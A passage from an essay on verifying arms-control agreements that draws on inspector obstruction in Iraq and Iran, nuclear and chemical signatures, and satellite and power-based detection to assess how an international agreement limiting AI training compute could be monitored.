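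The study concludes that an underwater cluster is possible but unlikely, mainly because hiding one on land is easier. In a mine, technicians can reach the machines. An ordinary industrial building is easier still, since servers can arrive in normal deliveries and staff can come and go without raising suspicion. According to the study, such sites may be easier to detect than an underwater cluster once they are running, but building them would attract far less attention.

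## Obstruction of inspectors

A net or a roof can hide a site from satellites, but not from an inspector who gets through the gate. A government that has let inspectors into the country and still wants to hide something has to interfere with their work. Obstruction means any act by an inspected state that keeps inspectors from making checks they have a right to make. It takes four main forms:

- **Delay:** inspectors get in, but later than they should.
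- **Refusal of access:** the state keeps them out of a place or away from records or people.
- **Removal of evidence:** the state takes away, destroys or cleans what inspectors came to examine.
- **Expulsion:** the state sends inspectors home or takes out their equipment.

A state can also obstruct inspections while staying within the rules. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says that the safeguards agreement formally permits such withdrawals, but that this one seriously affected inspections, particularly at the enrichment plants.

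### Trucks at Fallujah

Iraq used all four forms of obstruction between 1991 and 1998. In June 1991, a month after the first postwar inspection of Tarmiya, American intelligence told the IAEA that Iraq was storing large metal objects at the Abu Ghraib barracks near Baghdad. Guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by the time they got in, the objects were gone.

On 28 June the team arrived without warning at a military transport base near Fallujah, where Iraq had moved the objects. The commander refused to let them in. Some inspectors climbed a water tower by the gate and saw dozens of trucks leaving by another exit. Others drove after the convoy and photographed it, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots into the air. The photographs showed parts of calutrons, the machines Iraq had used to enrich uranium. Within about ten days, Iraq admitted having an electromagnetic enrichment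 program.

That September, a team of 44 led by David Kay searched offices in Baghdad for the program's records. Iraqi officials took the first batch of documents and returned only some. At another building the next day, the inspectors refused to hand over what they had found, and Iraq would not let them leave with it. They spent four days in the car park, talking to journalists by satellite telephone. Under pressure from the Security Council, Iraq let the inspectors leave with the papers once both sides had listed them. Documents from that mission described weapon design work at Al Atheer.

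In July 1992, inspectors expected to find weapons records in Iraq's Ministry of Agriculture, but Iraq refused them entry for about three weeks. A new team eventually went in and found nothing relevant, which could mean that Iraq had moved the records or that they had never been there. In an earlier standoff, the inspectors had won because they already had the documents.

### Palaces and the end of inspections

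By the late 1990s, Iraq and UNSCOM were arguing mainly about sites that Iraq said were too sensitive to inspect. UNSCOM suspected that the security units guarding Saddam Hussein were also moving hidden documents and equipment, so it wanted to inspect their bases and his palaces. Iraq said inspecting them would violate its sovereignty and threaten its leader. In November 1997 it expelled the American inspectors, then let them return a week later.

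In February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated access to eight "presidential sites", which contained more than 1,000 buildings. Diplomats had to accompany the inspectors. Iraq had known for months which sites the inspectors wanted to see, and many of the buildings were almost empty when the first visits took place in late March and early April.

Iraq suspended inspections in August 1998 and stopped all cooperation with UNSCOM at the end of October. It backed down in November under threat of air strikes, but UNSCOM reported in December that it still could not do its work. UNSCOM withdrew its own staff on 16 December, hours before American and British bombing began, although people often say that Iraq expelled them. Iraq then refused to let inspectors back until November 2002.

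### Obstruction without a stockpile

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons program. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, but that Saddam Hussein had wanted to keep the knowledge needed to resume weapons work after sanctions ended.

Iraq obstructed inspectors for years even though it had no stockpile of weapons of mass destruction to hide. According to the Survey Group, Saddam wanted Iran to believe that he might still have such weapons. He also feared that the United States would use the inspections to find him. Iraq also had real secrets, including past lies, illegal purchases and missiles that flew farther than the permitted 150 kilometres.

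Iraq had also made it much harder for itself to prove that it had disarmed. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons and kept poor records, because it wanted to hide how many it once had. When it later told the truth about the destruction, it had few documents to support its account. In early 2003 it dug up the remains of more than a hundred bombs so that UNMOVIC could count them.

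In the months before the 2003 war, Iraq generally gave inspectors prompt access. UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites, and complained mainly about missing documents and the difficulty of interviewing scientists in private. Governments that inferred Iraq had hidden weapons relied heavily on its conduct in the 1990s and on the gaps in its accounts.

The value of obstruction as evidence depends on how likely an innocent state would be to do the same:

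$$\frac{P(\text{weapons} \mid \text{obstruction})}{P(\text{none} \mid \text{obstruction})} = \frac{P(\text{weapons})}{P(\text{none})} \times \frac{P(\text{obstruction} \mid \text{weapons})}{P(\text{obstruction} \mid \text{none})}.$$

Obstruction of inspectors is weaker evidence of hidden weapons when a state without weapons would also be likely to obstruct. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds and thinks a state with hidden weapons would obstruct inspectors 90 per cent of the time. If a state without weapons would do so only 10 per cent of the time, obstruction raises the probability of weapons to 90 per cent. If a frightened dictator with no weapons left to hide would do so 60 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, but many analysts before the 2003 Iraq war seem to have treated obstruction as stronger evidence than it was. A CIA review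 in 2006 concluded that they had paid too little attention to what else such a regime would want to protect.

At Fallujah in 1991, inspectors had photographs of the calutron parts, so they did not need to infer anything from the guards' behaviour. The obstruction helped inspectors decide where to look, and they found prohibited equipment. In 2003, governments relied on Iraq's past obstruction instead of discoveries of prohibited equipment.

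Refusals would also be hard to interpret under a compute agreement. A company might refuse inspectors to protect a training method, and an army might refuse them because the data center also houses intelligence work. The agreement could treat refusal as a breach in itself, with its own consequences. Governments could then respond without having to claim that the refusal proved a hidden training run.

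### Sites that Iran cleared

Iran has repeatedly altered or cleared sites before inspectors could sample them, with mixed success. The Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran was nominally a watch factory, but Iran had secretly tested centrifuges there. In June 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, called on Iran to let inspectors take environmental samples at the workshop (IAEA 2003). Later that year an IAEA spokeswoman told RFE/RL that the inspectors had "finally" been given access. Iran had substantially renovated the building by the time they took samples in August, about five months after their first visit.

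The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas. Some particles were highly enriched, which suggested that Iran had made highly enriched uranium itself, but the IAEA later traced most of them to used parts bought through the Khan network. The particles proved that Iran had done undeclared work, but they could also have led inspectors to overestimate how far it had gone.

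Iran cleared Lavisan-Shian, a military research site in Tehran, before inspectors visited. An opposition group had publicly named the site in May 2003. According to Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, workers dismantled the buildings, removed the rubble and scraped the ground between about January and March 2004. The IAEA asked for access on 22 June and visited six days later (IAEA 2004). *IAEA Says Disputed Iranian Site Housed Military Research* reported that the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, praised Iran for responding promptly. Diplomats quoted in Gulf News' *No sign of nuke work at suspect Iran site* said soil samples from the site showed no nuclear material.

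The damaging delay was the 13 months between the site's exposure and the IAEA's request. The opposition group had linked the site to biological weapons, which may explain why nuclear inspectors did not ask sooner. Iran's six-day delay mattered little, because the evidence had probably disappeared months earlier.

In 2022 the IAEA nevertheless concluded that Iran had drilled a disc of natural uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian and chemically processed the flakes. It then stopped pursuing the matter, because Iran was giving it little information and had levelled the site long before.

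Demolition was less effective at Varamin, where the IAEA believes Iran ran a pilot uranium-processing plant between 1999 and 2003. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004, but inspectors still found particles of processed uranium there in August 2020. At Turquzabad, a storage site, satellite images showed Iran scraping the ground from November 2018, and samples inspectors took in February 2019 contained several types of uranium particle. The IAEA thinks containers from Varamin ended up at Turquzabad and that Iran moved some of them to an unknown location in 2018. The particles showed that nuclear material or contaminated equipment had been at Turquzabad, but not where it went. In a reply the IAEA circulated in 2025, Iran blamed the contamination on sabotage.

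### Cameras and closed plants

Cameras let inspectors know what happened between their visits. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reports that it can never restore its record of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Even if inspectors returned and counted every centrifuge Iran showed them, they could not be sure there were no others.

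Inspectors' access shrank much further after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran ended the agreement in November. It did let inspectors into undamaged facilities, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*, an Associated Press report from February 2026. Further attacks began the day after the report, and inspections stopped again.

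The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reports that between February and June 2026 the agency inspected only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the Bushehr power plant. The agency did not know the exact location of a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the 2025 attacks began, but it could not say where that material was. Satellite images showed vehicles regularly entering and leaving the area around a tunnel complex that had held some of the uranium, but not what they were carrying.

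On 24 June the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Five months later, Iran had still not admitted inspectors to any of the bombed sites, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the IAEA could not rule out that month that Iran had diverted declared material.

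Iran may be hiding the uranium to keep the option of building a bomb or to protect the material from attack, and refusing inspectors is consistent with both. In late November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Iran still has a legal duty to account for the material. But other governments should not treat its refusal as proof of a weapons program, because Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had destroyed its stockpiles of banned weapons.

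### How long evidence survives

Whether delay defeats an inspection depends on two times. Let $T_d$ be the time between a state's learning that inspectors want access and their arrival inside. Let $T_s$ be the time evidence survives once the state starts trying to remove it. Inspectors can expect to find the evidence only if

$$T_s > T_d.$$

Uranium particles often pass this test easily. Particles at Varamin lasted at least 16 years and survived the plant's demolition. Israel destroyed an undeclared reactor in Syria in 2007, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that samples taken in 2024 still contained uranium from human activity. Inspectors took those samples at sites linked to the reactor, not at the reactor itself. Lavisan-Shian shows that particles don't always last long.

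Agreements set different limits on how long a state can delay inspectors. The Additional Protocol normally requires access within 24 hours, or two hours for some buildings on a site that inspectors are already visiting. The 2015 Iran deal allowed disputes over access to undeclared sites to last up to 24 days. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state gets at least 12 hours' notice of a challenge inspection and can hold inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, a total of about five days.

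Could a state empty a data centre in five days? A typical server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms. Suppose a small crew needs half an hour to disconnect one and load it onto a truck. With $N$ chips and $k$ crews, removal takes

$$T_s = \frac{N}{8} \times \frac{0.5}{k} \text{ hours}.$$

Ten crews could remove 1,000 chips in about six hours. Fifty crews working around the clock would need just over five days to remove 100,000. These are rough guesses, and finding enough trucks and storage might take longer. Still, the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable would be far too slow for a small cluster and barely fast enough for a very large one. Inspectors who arrived too late would find the empty hall and its power and cooling equipment, but could not tell from these which chips the hall had held.

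Digital evidence can disappear much faster. An operator can delete ordinary logs in minutes. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and an operator with a fast connection could copy it elsewhere in a few minutes and then delete the original. The state would want to keep a copy, so the weights might survive for years without inspectors finding them.

| Evidence | How long a state might delay access | How long the evidence might survive removal |
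|---|---|---|
| Uranium particles | Five months at Kalaye | Often more than 15 years, but perhaps not at a thoroughly cleared site |
| Paper documents | Four days to three weeks in Iraq | Hours, if the state is willing to move or destroy them |
| Installed chips | Five days under chemical weapons rules | Six hours for 1,000 chips, five days for 100,000 |
| Logs held by the operator | The same five days | Minutes |
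| Model weights | The same five days | Minutes at the site, though a hidden copy could last indefinitely |

No realistic access deadline is short enough to stop an operator from deleting logs and weights, so the verifier would need to collect evidence before any dispute began. The network taps described earlier would do this by giving the verifier a hash of each record. If the operator later deleted the records, it could not produce them when asked, and that failure would reveal a problem.

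Inspectors could watch a site's exits for chips being removed. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the inspected state to start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. Including the minimum notice before arrival, traffic could go unrecorded for about a day. At the rate assumed above, fifty crews could remove roughly 19,000 chips in that time. A compute agreement would therefore need faster exit monitoring or permanent cameras at declared sites.

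Delay also gives a state time to continue the prohibited work. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s perform $10^{24}$ operations in less than six hours. A four-day standoff like the one in the car park would leave time for 17 training runs at the level that Scher and colleagues would prohibit. To prevent this, an agreement could require operators to switch off their accelerators whenever monitoring stops. Satellites or power meters might help confirm that a large site had complied.

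### What else inspectors learn

Before her work with Volpe, Vaynman had studied the conflict between detection and secrecy with another political scientist, Andrew Coe. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring has to satisfy two conditions. It must reveal enough to assure other states that nobody is cheating, but not so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. If $m$ is the amount of monitoring, an agreement is possible only when

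$$m_{\text{assurance}} \le m \le m_{\text{security}}.$$

If one side needs more monitoring to be assured of compliance than the other can allow without endangering its security, no level of monitoring will work, even when both sides would prefer to limit their weapons.

After the Gulf War, UN inspectors from UNSCOM had to study the Iraqi units that were hiding documents, which also protected Saddam Hussein. The same information could help a foreign government attack him. UNSCOM also depended on governments, especially the United States, for intelligence and equipment.

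In early 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraq. According to the *Post*, American technicians had, without telling UNSCOM, hidden antennas in the system that relayed pictures from its monitoring cameras. The December 1998 bombing had included targets connected with Saddam's security forces. Iraq's complaints about spying, which many governments had dismissed as an excuse, were therefore partly justified.

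Espionage explains only part of Iraq's behaviour. In 1991 Iraq was hiding calutrons and weapon designs, and it would have obstructed any competent inspectors. By 1998 it had much less to hide and a better reason to fear the inspections, so Coe and Vaynman's argument fits that period better.

It also fits Iran's current claim, reported in Savage Minds' newsletter article *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, that demands for inspections during a war are an attempt to gather intelligence for further attacks. Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to Israel and the United States. The article gives no evidence for that accusation, but inspectors who found the missing uranium would learn where it was.

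An article in War on the Rocks applies the argument to AI. It describes a hypothetical agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. Checking chip inventories, network traffic and workloads could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Even regular summary reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The hourly power readings suggested earlier to limit concealment would have the same drawback, and a rival could store them and learn more from them later with better AI tools.

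The article proposes "filterability" as the remedy, meaning that evidence of compliance should be technically separable from everything else and that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. If the *Post*'s account is right, UNSCOM's camera system failed this test badly. The article concedes that nobody knows whether monitoring of frontier compute could pass it against a determined state.

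Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, pointing out that the internet already relies on cryptography for verification on a global scale. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete. A bank and its online customer usually trust their own devices and worry about an outsider, whereas each government under a treaty would suspect the other of tampering with the verification hardware itself. Harack and colleagues' scheme therefore needs a computing centre that both sides have checked. They also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

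Inspectors can sometimes avoid the tradeoff by staying outside. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the traffic leaving its gate, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, and both teams could look for banned missiles without touring the production line. Inspectors at a data centre's gate could count accelerators going in and out while learning almost nothing about the models inside. This would help detect diversion, but not prohibited training on chips that were supposed to be there.

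### Inspections that nobody requests

The right to request a challenge inspection is of little use if governments won't exercise it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had this right since 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons must carry out a requested inspection unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. No member has ever requested one, although the United States has publicly accused several members of violating the convention.

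Requesting an inspection would force the accuser to reveal something about its intelligence. If the inspectors found nothing, because the accusation was wrong or the accused state had moved the evidence in time, that state could claim the inspection had cleared it. Other governments might retaliate with requests of their own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states tend not to use their right to request inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. In an AI agreement, the most likely suspects would include the great powers themselves.

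One proposed solution is to let the monitoring system trigger inspections automatically when it detects unusual computing activity. Governments would not have to make an accusation, but false alarms could be frequent. If an agreement covered 500 data centres and each produced one false alarm every ten years, inspectors would have to respond about once a week. That might be an advantage, because governments would be less likely to take routine inspections as an insult. The main limitation is that an undeclared data centre would not send data to the monitoring system. An automatic trigger there would have to rely on outside information, such as electricity records, which the suspected government might control.

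A quota also lets a country request an inspection without accusing the other side of cheating. During the test ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, according to War on the Rocks. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at declared sites. Both countries routinely used nearly all of their inspections until the pandemic halted them in 2020.

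A compute agreement could give each major party a similar number of short-notice visits to any building above a certain electrical capacity, without requiring it to explain its choices. If a country had 2,000 such buildings and inspectors chose 20 at random each year, they would have a 1 per cent chance per year of visiting a particular hidden cluster. Intelligence would greatly improve those odds. Because some visits would be random, a government could act on a secret source without revealing that it had one.

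## Physical signatures of weapons work and of AI training

A few random visits a year would rarely find a hidden cluster. Inspectors need something to point them to the right building and, once inside, evidence of what happened there. Both often come from signatures, the physical traces that let outsiders recognise an activity, such as a particle of enriched uranium or an unusually hot roof.

A signature is specific if only the prohibited activity produces it, and generic if permitted activities produce it too. Nuclear inspectors can look for several nearly specific traces, while a training run mainly gives off heat, as any heavy computing does. The argument that this difference will make compute harder to verify than nuclear weapons is partly right, but it does not separate finding a site from proving what its owner did there.

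### Particles, gases and residues

Soil and dust everywhere contain a little natural uranium, but nothing in nature produces enriched uranium. Plants that handle uranium leave tiny specks of it on walls and equipment. Inspectors collect these specks by swiping surfaces, as they did to collect plutonium in North Korea. A laboratory picks out the uranium particles and measures their isotopes with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about five trillionths of a gram but holds some ten billion uranium atoms, enough to show whether anyone has enriched it.

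The National Academies judge it highly likely that sampling at a suspect facility would reveal any significant undeclared enrichment or reprocessing. But particles can show how uranium was processed without showing where. For example, most of the highly enriched uranium particles found at Iran's Kalaye workshop had arrived on imported parts.

Reprocessing also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that builds up in reactor fuel and escapes when operators dissolve the fuel. Krypton reacts with almost nothing, so it is very hard to trap, and the wind can carry it for many kilometres. Civilian reprocessing plants release it too, so detecting it near a licensed plant would show very little. In a country that has declared no reprocessing, a fresh local source would be strong evidence of a violation. How specific a signature is therefore depends on what the agreement permits as well as on the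 physics.

Some traces also show how much material was produced, which swipe samples cannot. Many plutonium reactors contain graphite with small impurities such as titanium. As the reactor runs, these impurities absorb neutrons and become heavier isotopes. Their isotope ratios therefore show how many neutrons the reactor produced and, with a model of the reactor, how much plutonium it could have made. The National Academies cite an error as low as 2 per cent, which would still leave about 1.5 tons uncertain at Hanford, the American site that reportedly made 76.4 tons of plutonium in graphite reactors.

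Chemical weapons can leave residues in soil. The nerve agent sarin reacts with water and soon disappears, but it leaves isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, a strong sign of sarin. That compound slowly breaks down into methylphosphonic acid, which several nerve agents leave behind. In 1992 human rights investigators collected soil at Birjinni, a Kurdish village in northern Iraq that Iraqi aircraft had bombed in August 1988. British government chemists found sarin's breakdown products in the soil, nearly four years after the attack.

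A chemical trace can also look more specific than it is. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, partly because a soil sample from nearby seemed to contain a compound used to make the nerve agent VX. Outside chemists asked whether the compound could have had another source, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the factory made weapons.

### Neutrons from two missiles

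The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the two as identical from the outside. However, the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

Plutonium constantly emits neutrons, and many of them pass through a missile's casing. This let inspectors identify the type of missile in a closed canister by putting a detector beside it and comparing the reading with reference measurements. They did this without opening the canister or seeing how the warheads worked.

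A compute agreement lacks a test like this one, which distinguished a permitted object from a prohibited one that looked the same. But inspectors had to stand next to the missile. The National Academies put the range for detecting bomb material by its radiation at roughly 100 metres or less, and shielding shortens it further, so a detector like this is no help in searching a country for hidden warheads.

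### What a training run gives off

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. SatVu (2025), a company that sells satellite images, published a thermal image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-metre resolution. It showed the cooling systems and substations operating. The site belonged to a bitcoin mining company, so the heat showed that the data centre was busy but not whether it was doing AI work.

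Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for data centres by finding buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips inside run constantly. This should help to tell a data centre from an office, but not from a bitcoin mine, which also runs all day.

The electrical load has the same weakness. A training cluster draws a large, steady amount of power, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts per site. That average is more than seven times the load of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

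Cooling equipment is more distinctive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the three features that mark an AI data centre in satellite images. Together they can show that a building is probably a data centre, but Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

A training run would be hard to identify from its network traffic. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but almost all of it stays inside the building. An outsider would see occasional transfers of data and software, which many businesses also make.

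Fluctuations in power use come closer to identifying training. The chips in a large run tend to calculate and exchange results in step, so the whole site's power use can jump up and down. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when training its Llama 3 models. Serving many separate users should produce a smoother load, so a meter on the supply could perhaps distinguish training from inference. It could not distinguish a permitted run from a prohibited one, because the two may differ only in how long they last. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a run that stops at $0.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations is legal with approval and monitoring, but one that continues to $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ is prohibited.

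### Three premises

The argument that compute is harder to verify goes as follows:

1. Weapons work leaves specific signatures.
2. AI training leaves only generic ones.
3. Inspectors need specific signatures to establish a violation.

Nuclear reprocessing supports the claim that weapons work leaves specific signatures, but centrifuges support it less well. According to the National Academies, a centrifuge plant may routinely release extremely little, and the uranium gas that does escape soon turns into compounds that also occur naturally, distinguishable only by their altered isotope ratio. Finished weapons are even harder to detect, because a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them with no outward sign. Biological weapons support the claim least, since many of the germs occur in nature and the equipment has civilian uses.

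The specific signatures are also most useful to people who already have access or a good idea of where to look. The IAEA could not use the particles at Kalaye until its inspectors could get into the workshop. Air sampling works over longer distances, but its range depends on the weather, how much material the plant releases and how much background radiation other sources produce. Neither the inspectors nor the cheating state can reliably predict all of these factors.

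The signatures of AI training that can be detected from outside the building are largely generic. The network taps described earlier could supply more specific evidence inside a declared data centre, but not in a secret one.

Fujimoto and Benz defend a broader version of this premise, arguing that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while nothing comparable can reveal an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance. Methods for studying the internal workings of models are too immature to settle a dispute between governments. This objection is strong against a treaty that limits how AI behaves, but weaker against one that limits accelerators, because counting chips is an ordinary physical measurement.

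Inspectors do not always need a signature specific to AI training to establish a violation. If an agreement prohibits only certain kinds of training, they need evidence of what the chips were doing. But if it requires every large cluster to be registered, heat or an unexplained power line could lead inspectors to an unregistered hall, and counting the accelerators there would prove the violation. Similarly, krypton-85, a gas released when spent nuclear fuel is reprocessed, can be evidence of a violation where a country has declared no reprocessing.

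An owner's explanation can also make a generic signature more informative. Baker and colleagues give the example of a big AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations. Such a company would have little reason to run so many, even though weather forecasting is a real use of computers.

### Fordow and a 10-megawatt cluster

Even if an agreement makes proof easier, someone still has to find the site. A large computing cluster can be easier to find than an enrichment plant because it uses far more power.

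The National Academies estimate that a plant with 10,000 centrifuges would need about 300 kilowatts and 10,000 square metres of floor. It could produce 250 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, which the IAEA would count as enough for roughly ten bombs. Many large commercial buildings use as much electricity. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, so at the same power per machine it would use

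$$3{,}000 \times \frac{300\ \text{kW}}{10{,}000} = 90\ \text{kW}.$$

This estimate is based on a generic plant, not a measurement of Fordow. Iran's early centrifuges may have been less efficient than the National Academies assumed, and a plant inside a mountain needs ventilation. Koopmanschap and Barten put 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts. (The earlier figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which includes cooling, would give 14 megawatts.) Even if Fordow used ten times the estimate, it would draw less than a tenth as much power as the cluster.

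A plutonium reactor is a better match for the largest clusters. The National Academies calculate that a reactor able to make ten bombs' worth of plutonium a year would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, and that infrared satellites could detect it. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a cluster of about 180,000 H100s would give off as much heat.

The advantage disappears as the cluster shrinks. A site with the estimated power use of Fordow could run 64 H100s. At the efficiency assumed earlier, they would need about a year to perform the $10^{24}$ operations that Scher and colleagues would prohibit. A site using 300 kilowatts could run about 214 H100s and reach that total in three and a half months. Under a limit that strict, a prohibited cluster can be as inconspicuous as a secret enrichment plant, and inspectors who reach it have nothing comparable to uranium particles to look for.

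Analysts can also misread large emissions, as they did at Tarmiya, where the substation could have supplied about 125,000 H100s.

### How small a cluster satellites can find

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. It also proposes looking for unauthorised sites by their energy use, which is closely related to how much computing they do. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious about detection because they ask how the evidence changes with size.

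Their answer depends mostly on cooling. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit into about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. That combination is unusual, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. But the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so 3 per cent is well over 100,000. Many of these probably have small rooftop units that look different from the tall arrays a cluster would need, but analysts would still have many buildings to rule out.

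A cluster a tenth of that size could use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible outside | If nobody hides it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
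| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Mostly detectable | Cannot be ruled out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hotel's | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign |

The smaller the clusters inspectors are looking for, the more innocent sites they have to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, which doesn't include other buildings with similar power use. An inspectorate could plausibly investigate every data centre above 10 megawatts, but it would have trouble investigating every one above 0.1 megawatts.

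One recommendation is to combine satellite images with power records, on the grounds that the two are independent. This makes sense for a disguised building, since one that looks like a warehouse might still use an unusual amount of electricity. But the two are less independent when analysts are trying to rule out false alarms, because a factory with a large cooling plant usually uses a lot of electricity too and would look suspicious in both. Analysts also need the utility's help to get power records, and a hidden site might not appear in them.

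Other sensors have narrower uses. Scher and Thiergart note that agencies already have ways to detect underground construction. Vibration sensors can pick up activity below ground, but someone has to place them near the suspected site, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion. Heat is unlikely to reveal an underwater cluster unless the water is very shallow or calm.

### The evidence behind the 10-megawatt figure

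The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based largely on one piece of open research, the Data Center Classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program recognises data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

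Four misses are very little evidence. If the program really had a chance $p$ of finding a small site, it would miss four in a row with probability $(1-p)^4$. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.53.$$

By the usual statistical standard, the result is compatible with a program that finds about half of all small data centres. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the result doesn't cover that range. The size at which detection starts to fail could be well below 10 megawatts.

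The perfect score for larger sites also needs caution, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many there were. If there were only ten, the program could still miss about a quarter of larger sites in general. If there were a hundred, it could miss about 3 per cent.

They also give no rate of false alarms, which matters when searching a whole country. In a country with 100,000 large industrial buildings, a program that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would produce about 1,000 false alarms, far more than inspectors could visit under a quota like New START's.

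The test also did not involve a government trying to hide something. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that active concealment is poorly studied, and they cannot rule out that it could hide clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open researchers can. The limit of 10,000 is therefore best read as a rough indication of what public methods can detect when nobody is hiding anything.

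Epoch AI's larger effort to map data centres doesn't settle whether hidden ones can be found, because it relies heavily on leads. When published satellite images don't reveal a site's exact location, Epoch AI searches for documents such as building permits, which often contain an address. Finding a data centre from a permit is much easier than searching a country for one whose owner never applied. The group warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing. It adds that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is using it.

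### New chips need less power

The 10-megawatt line will also correspond to more computing as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 megawatts for its computing equipment. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI expects 904,000 at 395 megawatts. If Google adds the new chips and keeps the old ones, the extra capacity will need

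$$\frac{395 - 237}{904{,}000 - 199{,}000} \approx 0.22\ \text{kW per H100-equivalent},$$

compared with about 1.2 kilowatts for the chips already there.

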